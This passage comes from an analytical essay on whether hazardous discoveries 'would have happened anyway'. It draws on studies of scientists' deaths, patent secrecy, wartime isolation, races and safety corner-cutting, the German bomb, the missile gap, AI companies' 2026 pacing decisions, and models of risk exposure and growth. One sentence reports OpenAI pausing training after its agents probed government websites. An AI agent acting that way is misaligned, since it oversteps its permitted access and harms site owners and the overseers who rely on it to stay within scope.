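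Coauthors are the people most likely to be affected by losing a scientist, so their decline is weak evidence about the rest of the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied everyone who worked on the same topics. They started with 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and used an algorithm that groups papers by title, abstract and keywords to identify 3,076 narrow subfields around those scientists' recent work. They compared these with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. They excluded the eminent scientists' own papers.

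After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had accounted for only about 11% of the papers, the estimated total rose by 5.2%, although that estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be zero. Grants followed the same pattern.

On these figures, a field easily recovers its volume of work, which fits the "would have happened anyway" defense. But most of the new papers came from people outside the subfield and drew on different literature. The number of papers citing earlier work in the subfield did not increase, while the number citing none of it rose by about 14%. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics, and their papers were unusually influential. The number among the most cited 1% of all biomedical papers rose by 38%, while the number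 in the least cited quarter hardly changed.

When a leading scientist is gone, other people take up the subject, but not necessarily her line of research. Suppose she was about to show that a particular mutation lets a virus escape existing vaccines. Azoulay and colleagues' study gives reason to expect that work on the virus would continue without her, but it gives no estimate of when anyone would test that mutation. Critics also can't assume that the field would have been less dangerous without her. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stay away because they are reluctant to challenge a field's leader, and the strong work they do once the leader is gone could include hazards of its own.

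Both studies concern scientists who were removed late in life. The 452 stars died at an average age of 61, leaving behind an average of 138 papers, as well as any methods they had developed and the students and colleagues they had worked with. Their fields would have looked different if they had never entered them, so the small losses after their deaths can't show that a field's founder was replaceable at the beginning. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, which has tiny teams, or particle physics, which has enormous ones.

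From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics of all ages from German universities, many of them at once. Some departments lost several leading figures while others lost nobody. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared these departments in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) and found no evidence that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed became less productive when they lost colleagues in their department. In *Quality Matters* (2010), however, he had found that doctoral students in mathematics did worse when their departments lost eminent professors.

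That difference affects how many years a counterfactual comparison must cover. The loss of a teacher shows up in discoveries that her students would have made ten or twenty years later, and a study of her colleagues' output over the next few years would miss it. Dismissal is also an imperfect stand-in for absence, because many of the expelled scientists resumed their work abroad. A discovery that Germany lost might still have been made on time in Britain or the United States.

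### Withholding and releasing results

When a paper is removed, its author still has the result. The American patent office created this situation on a large scale during the Second World War, when it ordered thousands of inventors not to disclose the inventions in their applications. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view fairly effectively, and that they reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the hidden ones. Inventors also moved away from the fields in which the office imposed secrecy.

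Gross's results count against the idea that publication makes no difference because everybody in the field already knows. They don't show how long other inventors would have taken to find the hidden inventions. An engineer who never cites a secret radar circuit may have designed an equivalent one, or may have gone into another line of work and never needed it.

A later change in American law worked in the opposite direction. In 2000 the patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, instead of keeping them confidential until it granted a patent, which could take years. Lück and colleagues compared applications from just before and just after the change. According to Clancy, they found that earlier publication reduced by 5 to 15% the number of later applications that overlapped with a pending one. Some inventors had evidently been repeating work because they could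 not see that someone else had already done it.

This is direct evidence of the forestalling that Merton believed in, but the effect was modest. Inventors still filed at least 85% as many overlapping applications after they could look at earlier ones. As with the patent rejections, some of those inventors may have been copying, so the remaining overlap does not measure independent discovery either.

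Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu examined the same reform in *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), comparing American patents with unaffected European patents on the same inventions. The American patents received more citations and received them sooner, and very similar inventions overlapped less. Earlier disclosure thus sped up follow-on work and reduced duplication. For a dangerous invention, the faster follow-on work probably matters more than the reduced duplication, because a rival who gives up duplicating the invention can now read how it works.

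Making information easier to find can have an effect even when it is already public. Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley tested this with a randomized experiment in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2018). They commissioned encyclopedia articles on scientific topics that Wikipedia lacked, posted a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. The wording of later journal papers moved toward that of the posted articles. Because they chose those articles at random, a general rise in interest in a topic cannot explain the difference.

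None of those articles contained a new discovery, so the experiment weakens a related defense, that a review or summary does no harm because every fact in it was already in print. A clear account of scattered results may save readers months of searching. But the experiment measured changes in wording, and scientists can borrow a phrase or a reference without gaining any new ability.

### Communities cut off from one another

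War and politics have occasionally cut scientists off from a whole country's results. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of how the First World War split scientists into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, international conferences largely stopped, and the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%.

If other researchers would have made the same discoveries anyway, the two sides should have kept finding similar things in parallel. To test this, the economists measured how closely each paper's title resembled the most similar titles from its own side and from the other. Before 1914, an American paper's title was about as similar to its nearest German counterparts as to its nearest American ones. During the war, the similarity between the two sides' titles fell year after year. It stopped falling once journals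 circulated again, but the two sides did not fully converge. Titles are a crude guide to content, and the war also gave each side new problems to work on, so the missing journals did not cause all of the divergence.

The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran, whose work Clancy also summarizes, describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability in Moscow from the 1930s. It attracted students such as Vladimir Arnold, who as a young man solved a famous Hilbert problem and opened up a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had failed to solve one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the separation ended, he took it to a Soviet colleague. Soviet mathematicians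 had worked extensively on problems of that kind.

Diaconis's case counts against the defense because a capable person looked for the result and did not find it for two decades. But it is a single case, remembered because it was striking. Although American mathematicians began to cite Soviet papers much more often after 1990, Clancy notes that neither the number of papers nor the citations to them changed much overall. He does not claim the expertise to say how much mathematics had gained. American mathematics seems to have prospered without the Soviet results, even though it lacked some particular results for decades, much as biomedical subfields kept up their output after a leading scientist died.

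Isolation probably does more to delay a discovery than the loss of a single paper would. An American who lacked one Soviet theorem also lacked the lemmas behind it, the seminar where people discussed it and the teacher who thought the question worth asking. When only one hazardous paper is missing, the related work and the people who understand it are still available, so the next researcher starts from a much better position.

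### From averages to one dangerous paper

Most of these studies count papers, patents or citations, and a count can stay the same while the dates of particular discoveries change by years. Counts make it especially hard to distinguish slower follow-up work from later independent discovery. Suppose a new laboratory method would normally lead to ten follow-up papers a year, or 100 over a decade, but a government keeps the method secret. An economist later finds only 60 papers on the subject from that decade. A second laboratory may have published the same method after four years, with the loss of the 40 papers that would have appeared before then. Or nobody may have found the method again, and all 60 papers came from people who used a different one. Both cases produce the same count, but the lead time is four years in the first and more than ten in the second.

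If a malicious reader could use the method as soon as it appeared, the date of the next independent discovery matters most. If the method is harmless until other scientists have spent years improving it, the pace of follow-up work also matters, and a secrecy order that only slowed the improvements could still have delayed the danger.

Subfields also differ in how easily outsiders can replace lost work, and a defender could investigate those differences. In the study of 452 deaths, outsiders were slower to enter subfields whose members shared a narrow set of techniques or belonged to a close network of collaborators, and subfields where the star's former allies controlled grants or journals. If only one such group can perform a dangerous technique, others are therefore unlikely to replace its work quickly, even if the average subfield recovers within five years. Replacement becomes easier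 once the group publishes a protocol detailed enough for outsiders to follow.

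## How competition changes what rivals would have done

A published protocol gives outsiders the means to repeat a dangerous result. An announcement without a method can also change what they do, because they learn that the goal is reachable and that someone else has reached it. A rival may then hire more people, obtain money that a committee had refused, or drop the project because it has lost the race.

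A laboratory might have a 5% chance each year of working out a dangerous technique. A competitor then announces that it has the technique but keeps the method secret. In response, the laboratory's director assigns thirty more people to the problem, which raises the yearly chance to 25% and cuts the average wait from twenty years to four. If the laboratory succeeds in the third year, the competitor can claim that the discovery was only three years away. But without the announcement, the yearly chance would have stayed at 5%, and the chance of success within three years would have been 14% instead of 58%. The announcement also does harm, because a second party gets the technique sixteen years earlier on average.

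Announcements can also lower a rival's chances. American inventors, for example, filed fewer overlapping patent applications once they could read one another's sooner. If the laboratory gives up after an announcement and its yearly chance of finding the technique drops to 1%, its failure over the next decade doesn't show that nobody else could have found it. A critic who relies on the 1% makes the same mistake as the defender, who also treats a rival's chances after the announcement as its chances without one.

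The higher figure is sometimes legitimate. An outside observer might have put the laboratory's yearly chance of success at 5% because she saw only a 20% chance that the technique could work, and a 25% yearly chance that the laboratory would succeed if it could. When she learns from the announcement that the technique works, she raises her figure to 25%, even though nobody at the laboratory has changed anything. The technique works in the comparison world as well, so 25% is the right rate there. A defender who wants to use that rate needs records from before the announcement showing that the laboratory already had the staff, budget and plans it had afterward.

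### News that something is possible

Such records will often show a change, because few organizations spend heavily on something that may be impossible. The reaction of German nuclear physicists to the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 shows how much even experts can learn just from hearing that something has worked. The Allies were holding them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recording their conversations. According to *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), they reacted to the news with disbelief. Werner Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word uranium. When the others said no, he decided that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, doubted that the Americans could have run a reactor long enough to produce material for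 a bomb.

The German scientists held at Farm Hall had worked on uranium for years. In 1942 the Germans had concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. The bombing of Hiroshima showed the scientists that the Americans had succeeded, even though the bomb's design remained secret. As prisoners they could do nothing with this information, so Farm Hall is evidence that the news changed their beliefs, not that it sped up a weapons program. The Soviet government could act on the same news, although its spies had already supplied much more.

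### A model of a race

Competition can also affect how carefully rivals work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. They suggest the model also fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the others. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is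 as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. However, it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra ε risk of disaster, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if that formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and five teams each choose one fifth, so the chance of disaster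 rises from 50% to 80%.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level depends on Δ, its capability lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, and winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. The two values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, and if the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would do better by overtaking. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a team that leads by 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

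Teams may also know their own capability but nobody else's, in which case the weaker ones take larger risks. For μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

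Less enmity reduces the danger, and more teams usually increase it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill at μ = 4 and enmity at *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. Disaster is never more likely when teams know nobody's capability than when they know only their own or everyone's. When both μ and enmity are low, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

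In this model, a team can do harm without changing the date of any discovery. A fifth team that finishes last and publishes nothing may still have led the winner to take fewer precautions. Its members could truthfully say that the AI would have arrived without them, but it would also have been more likely to be safe without them.

The percentages are not estimates for any real race. The model has one round and a fixed number of teams that are equally hostile to one another. News about a rival cannot attract new entrants or make a team more capable, so the model omits the reactions in the laboratory example. The teams also do not make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues point out that real teams might, and that secrecy could destroy the trust they would need. The benefit of ignorance in the model is therefore a weak argument for keeping progress secret in practice.

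### How much scientists hurry

There is evidence from structural biology that competition leads to haste. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the protein database in which they had counted simultaneous discoveries to compare promising proteins, which attract more teams, with unpromising ones (the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted citations). An unpromising protein typically took 1.8 years. Teams finished the promising ones about two and a half months faster, but the resulting models were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, as measured by how sharp the experimental data are and how well the model fits them.

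To test whether important proteins are simply harder to model, Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, which made little difference to the results. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to deposit a wide variety of structures, and who published only about a fifth of them in journals. In those groups, quality fell less as proteins became more promising, which fits the idea that racing causes much of the decline. The evidence on speed is weaker. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the difference in quality remained, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

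They then ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, about a tenth of those they had contacted. Participants asked to imagine a project with probably no competitor said they would take 17 months to finish it. Those asked to imagine a likely competitor said 11 months and planned slightly fewer checks.

A six-month difference is large compared with the lead times that defenders often claim. If a rival finishes one month after the first team but would have taken six months longer without the competition, the lead time is seven months rather than one. The figures come from what scientists said about an imaginary project, so they are better evidence of the direction of this error than of its size.

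This research supports the race model's assumption about cutting corners only by analogy, because it concerns poor-quality protein models rather than accidents. Later teams also recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at roughly $120,000 per structure, but a laboratory that has released a pathogen can't reverse the release by repeating its work.

Scientists may also overestimate how many rivals they have. In the survey, those who imagined an unpromising project estimated a 57% chance that another team was working on something very similar, and those who imagined a promising one estimated 72%. In the database, only about 8% of structures were in a race that Hill and Stein could detect. The two measures differ because "very similar" covers more than an identical protein and the database misses teams that gave up, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some scientists hurry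 to beat competitors who do not exist.

### The German bomb

An imagined competitor can be the reason for starting a project. Scientists in Germany were the first to split uranium, in 1938, and according to the Nuclear Museum, émigré physicists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were extremely worried that Germany would build an atomic bomb. They argued that if the Allies did not build the bomb, Germany would, which is a version of the "would have happened anyway" defense made in advance.

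In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about their work and assumed that they knew what the Americans knew and had acted on it. German physicists did know roughly the same things, but at about the time the United States moved from research to production, Germany decided that it could not spare the resources for a bomb and kept only a modest program of reactor research.

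The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, agreed that a German weapon was unlikely but refused to treat this as final while definite possibilities remained. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was telling members of Congress about the race with Germany in the past tense. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies to inspect German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one within a reasonable time. Groves seems to have had doubts until the following spring.

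Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, because he wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said that as soon as he arrived, early in 1944, he realized from the size of the American effort that his fear of a German bomb was groundless. According to the physicist Jeremy Bernstein's obituary of him in The New York Review of Books, he finally left because of evidence from Alsos, the Allied investigation of German nuclear research, which he heard from James Chadwick, the head of the British team. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Bernstein knew of no other scientist who left for that reason.

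*Rotblat Account* explains why others with the same original motive stayed on the project. Most often they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others were afraid for their careers. None of these reasons depended on a German competitor, so the project could continue after the race that had justified it was over.

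The Allies were not necessarily wrong to begin. People can be justified in acting on a reasonable belief that turns out to be false, and in 1942 the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. If a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a hundred times worse than an unnecessary Allied project, then by a simple calculation even a 2% chance of that monopoly was enough to justify a project that could prevent it.

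This reasoning makes stopping very hard, because intelligence can almost never rule out a German bomb entirely. It also leaves out what the Allies might do with a bomb if Germany had none. The justification lasts only while the belief behind it remains reasonable, so anyone who relies on it has to keep looking for evidence against that belief. It can show that people acted well, but it is not evidence of when Germany would have had a bomb. A physicist who joined for good reasons in 1942 could not claim in 1950 that the Germans would have built one in 1944 anyway. Forty years after he left, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

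### The missile gap

American officials made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested a missile able to reach the United States, and soon afterward it launched the first satellites. American intelligence agencies then judged that the missile program had an extremely high priority and might be a crash effort, according to a CIA history (1975). A 1959 estimate projected 140 to 200 such missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

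In 1961 US intelligence agencies first put the number of Soviet long-range missile launchers at 50 to 100. A memorandum that September, published by the State Department, called this figure probably too high. The new estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was 10 to 25, though Air Force intelligence dissented and held to about 50. The agencies thought the Soviet Union had probably decided to build only a few of its cumbersome early missiles while it developed better ones. Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the true number as four. As with the German bomb, Americans had inferred a rival's actions from its capabilities.

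Soviet leaders had encouraged the error with propaganda about their strength, so a rival may react to an announcement even when it is false.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a draft from November 1968, blamed the crisis mainly on the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights had made on officials, legislators and the public. It gave the intelligence estimates only a contributing role, but the CIA had helped to write them and so had an interest in playing down their influence. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* faults John F. Kennedy for consistently misdescribing the trend while he was running for president. It also calls part of the American response a "necessary and overdue adjustment", so the United States may have had good reasons for some of what it did even though it misjudged the race.

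### AI companies in 2026

Leading AI companies also cite their competitors as the reason they cannot slow down alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It revised that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

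One argument for such a rule is that a pause achieves little if a rival close behind carries on. The rule resembles the race model with known capabilities, in which a leader's safety level depends on its lead. But the rule treats the rival's speed as fixed, when some of that speed may be a reaction to Anthropic's progress. If two companies with similar capabilities both followed the rule, each would keep going because of the other.

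Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and its main competitor, OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic in September. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported him as saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. This is one insider's view of other people's motives, though two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

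In July, a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" raised the question of how fast AI should progress. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to ANI's report on the essay, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment. Rivals can evidently respond to restraint as well as to progress, although Altman's promise was about outside evaluators rather than the pace of progress.

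Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites, the Associated Press reported. Reuters then reported that internal safety tests had led OpenAI to shelve a release planned for October. OpenAI took both steps without an agreement that its competitors would stop too, so competition does not always prevent a company from pausing alone.

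## What an earlier arrival costs

A discovery that comes three years early may give people three more years to misuse it or leave them three fewer years to prepare for it. Sometimes it does neither, and the early arrival causes no harm. The outcome depends on the kind of danger and on when a defense arrives. A delay is most valuable if somebody uses the time to make things safer.

### State risk and step risk

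Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of danger in *Superintelligence*. State risk grows with time spent in a condition, as it does for a soldier who keeps his head above a parapet. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes once, from going through a transition. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the risk.

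A hazardous discovery can create an ongoing risk or a one-time risk. Once a recipe for a toxin is public, anyone who reads it can try it, and each additional year adds some risk. Starting up a new type of reactor for the first time is a one-time risk. If it has a 2% chance of ending in disaster whenever it happens, doing it three years early leaves the chance at 2%. Starting early adds risk only if engineers would have used those years to make the reactor safer. If they would have cut the chance to 1%, starting early added one percentage point.

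Many technologies carry both state and step hazards. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that faces a state hazard from operating its current system and a step hazard from training a stronger one. If the company slows down, it is exposed to the state hazard for longer, while the step hazard of reaching a given capability stays the same. In this model, slowing down therefore makes a catastrophe slightly more likely unless safety research uses the extra time to reduce the risk.

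The amount of protection gained in a year is therefore crucial. In Gan's main scenario, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the hazard about every 2.9 months, so a year would cut it to roughly a sixteenth. If the research were half as productive, a year would cut it only to a quarter. Gan fitted the scenario to the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A critic who complains that a paper led to the loss of a year of safety work therefore has to estimate what that year would have achieved.

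### A simple model of exposure

For state risk, lead time converts into harm fairly directly. Suppose a danger lasts from the discovery until a defense exists. If the lead time is *L* years and the discovery also brings the defense forward by *B* years, the period of exposure changes by *L* − *B* years. If the chance of misuse is *h* per year, the total chance changes by about *h*(*L* − *B*).

The figures below are hypothetical. They assume a lead time of three years and a 1% chance of misuse each year.

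| What happens to the defense | Defense comes earlier by | Change in exposure | Change in chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its date is fixed | 0 years | +3 years | about +3 points |
| Half the lead passes to it | 1.5 years | +1.5 years | about +1.5 points |
| Work on it starts only on discovery | 3 years | none | none |
| The discovery speeds it by more than the lead | 4 years | −1 year | about −1 point |

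The date might be fixed because the defense depends on a manufacturing technique that engineers are developing for other reasons. In the third row, the world is exposed for just as long as before, but the exposure starts three years earlier.

Multiplying the yearly chance by the number of years works only for small risks. In general, as Gan explains, a hazard that adds up to *H* gives a probability of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Three years at 1% gives 2.96%, close to the 3% from multiplication. Three years at 30% gives 59%, well below the 90% from multiplication.

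A long lead time matters less if a defense is coming anyway. In the earlier example of a rival who would probably have needed one year but had a 10% chance of needing twenty, the average lead time was 2.9 years. If a defense will arrive in eight years, the discovery is harmless after that, so the unlikely case adds eight years of exposure instead of twenty. The average falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 years. If no defense will ever exist, misuse is almost certain eventually whether or not the discovery comes early, and the lead time mainly affects when it happens.

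The yearly chance of misuse may change over time. A method might need equipment that only a few laboratories own now but that any workshop will be able to afford in ten years. Two years of exposure might carry a 2% risk of misuse today and a 6% risk then. If developing a defense takes two years whenever the discovery is made, it would be better to discover the method now. This is one of the better arguments for looking for dangers early, though it fails if the defense takes so long that the equipment becomes cheap first.

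Adding researchers may also speed up protective work only up to a point, because some of it takes the same time however many people do it. If a vaccine needs sixty researcher-years of laboratory work followed by a three-year trial, ten researchers would finish in nine years. If an alarming discovery attracts twenty more, they would finish in five, but no number of researchers could finish in less than three. An early discovery can therefore leave people exposed for longer than a later one would, even if it triples the number of researchers working on protection.

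Researchers who study a danger often say that their discovery prompted work on a defense. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else would have made the discovery anyway. If any discoverer would have prompted the same work, a discovery made three years early also brings the defense forward by three years, and people are exposed for just as long. The actual discoverer shortened that exposure only if she did something the next one would not have done, such as releasing the method together with a test that detects its use. She is then claiming that someone else would have caused the same harm but not provided the same benefit. That can be true, but she needs evidence about what the next discoverer would have done.

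### Do small early gains compound?

Some critics think that even a short lead time grows into a long one. The AI company Conjecture made this claim in a dispute about training AI models on human ratings. According to its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), progress looks exponential for a while, and moving an exponential up "even a little, early on can have large downstream consequences". In the accompanying graph, a slightly raised curve reaches a lethal level of capability much sooner.

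The arithmetic of steady growth does not support this. Let capability start at *A*₀ and grow at a constant rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is *A*₀*e*^(*gt*). It reaches a dangerous threshold *A*\* after ln(*A*\*/*A*₀)/*g* years. Now let a discovery raise capability once by a fraction *x*, so that every later value is (1 + *x*) times what it would have been. The time to the threshold becomes

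[ln(*A*\*/*A*₀) − ln(1 + *x*)] / *g*,

which is earlier by ln(1 + *x*)/*g*. The date of the discovery does not appear in this expression. At a growth rate of 50% a year, a one-off gain of 10% brings the threshold forward by about ten weeks, whether the gain comes ten years before the threshold or one.

The horizontal gap between the curves, which is how much sooner the danger comes, is always ten weeks. A graph can easily give the wrong impression because the vertical gap widens, from 10 points when capability is 100 to 1,000 points when capability is 10,000.

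The same gain in technology moves an economy further ahead in time when growth is slow. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an example in which technology suddenly rises by 22% in an economy growing at 2% a year, which moves it ten years ahead. At 50% a year, the same rise would move it about five months ahead.

A larger effect requires the discovery to raise the growth rate itself, for example by attracting investment that stays in the field. A permanent rise in growth from 50% to 55% a year brings the threshold forward by about eleven months if it is ten years away, but by only about one month if it is one year away. An early change does matter more in this case, as Conjecture says. But if growth returns to 50% after one year, the effect is the same as a one-off gain that brings the threshold forward by about five weeks.

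Growth may also speed up by itself, and the value of an early gain then depends on why. If better AI systems do AI research faster, growth might be 20% a year at low capability and 100% at high capability. A 10% gain would then save almost six months in the slow period but five weeks in the fast one. Early gains are therefore worth more, although the time saved doesn't increase afterward. If growth speeds up because chip factories are expanding on their own schedule, an early 10% gain is worth only about five weeks by the time growth has reached 100%.

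All of this assumes that the gain lasts. If rivals would have found the same improvement before the threshold was reached, and no later step would have had to wait for it, then the discovery does not make the danger arrive any earlier. This argument for the defense is strong when improvements are independent, but weak when each result is needed for the next.

Conjecture also warns that small contributions would add up if every safety researcher dismissed her own. The arithmetic supports this. At 50% growth, a 1% gain brings the threshold forward by about a week, and twenty such gains bring it forward by almost five months.

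### Order of arrival

Bringing a danger forward may add no exposure if the defense still arrives first. If a harmful method is due in 2033 and the defense in 2031, a discovery that moves the method to 2032 adds no exposure, while one that moves it to 2030 adds a year. Moving both dates forward by a decade would leave people as well protected as before.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues base a policy principle on this in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They propose delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing those that reduce it. The latter include defenses against a harmful technology, ways of making it safer, and less risky substitutes, such as low-emission energy in place of fossil fuels. Applying the principle requires somebody to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to change when it arrives, and they think both are sometimes possible. The principle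 is harder to apply when developing a defense requires creating the danger, for example when a vaccine can't be tested without making the virus it is meant to stop.

Economists who study growth and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent loss) have found an argument for growing faster. In the simplest model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. A growing society has to pass through every level of technology, and faster growth means less time at each. Faster growth therefore lowers the total risk if the higher levels eventually become safe enough; otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping growth wouldn't prevent catastrophe either, because the yearly risk would stay at its present level forever.

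They then let society choose how much consumption to give up for safety. Richer people are willing to give up more, so risk can rise and later fall as the economy grows, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner. In one simulation, the ten-year leap raises the chance of long-term survival from 65% to about 65.7%. The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may well be high.

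These results concern an acceleration of all technology, whereas a hazardous discovery usually brings forward one dangerous item. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this difference matters with a second model, in which protective tools and policies improve on a fixed schedule. The yearly hazard is technology multiplied by (1 + *t*)^(−2), which represents the improving protection. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the hazards over all future years add up to 2, which leaves a 14% chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the sum is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Someone who cites the general benefits of progress to defend a paper on making a pathogen more dangerous is using the first model where the second fits better.

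The case for speed is also weaker for step risk. Doubling the pace of development halves the time it takes. If it also doubles the risk per year, total risk stays the same, and if it quadruples the risk per year, total risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore call the effect of acceleration on this kind of risk ambiguous. Most of their results assume that governments respond optimally to risk, and they concede that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion in favor of speed.

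*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from similar models. It argues that safety deserves more weight than faster growth, other things being equal, because societies care more about safety relative to growth as they get richer. It suggests working on goals other than accelerating science, without trying to slow science down. An individual researcher following this advice would ask whether she could bring a defense forward instead of the danger.

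People who agree on the dates and probabilities can still disagree about whether an earlier arrival is bad. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine. On that basis, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who also counts possible future people would accept much less risk, since a catastrophe would prevent those people from ever existing. Bostrom's argument depends on the technology having enormous benefits, so it gives little support for hastening a discovery whose main use is to hurt people.

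### When the total effect is unknown

A more radical objection to putting a value on lead time is that, even if we knew exactly how much earlier a discovery came, we might have no adequate basis for judging whether its total long-run effects were good or bad. Philosophers call this cluelessness. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Small acts change who meets whom and therefore who is born, and those people have effects of their own. A paper that appears a month early does the same, so the deaths it foreseeably causes may be a tiny part of its consequences.

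Hilary Greaves answered part of this in "Cluelessness" (2016). For most acts, we have no reason to think that the unforeseeable effects are more likely to be good than bad. The bandit's victim might as easily have had a descendant who prevented a war. Greaves argues that we may treat such possibilities as canceling out and base our decisions on the effects we can foresee. If she is right, three extra years of exposure are still a reason to regret a discovery.

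But she thinks other cases are harder, because we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Hazardous discoveries are often like this. News of a dangerous weapon may lead governments to sign a treaty while only two of them can build it, or it may start an arms race that would otherwise have begun in calmer times. These possibilities don't cancel out just because we can't tell which matters more.

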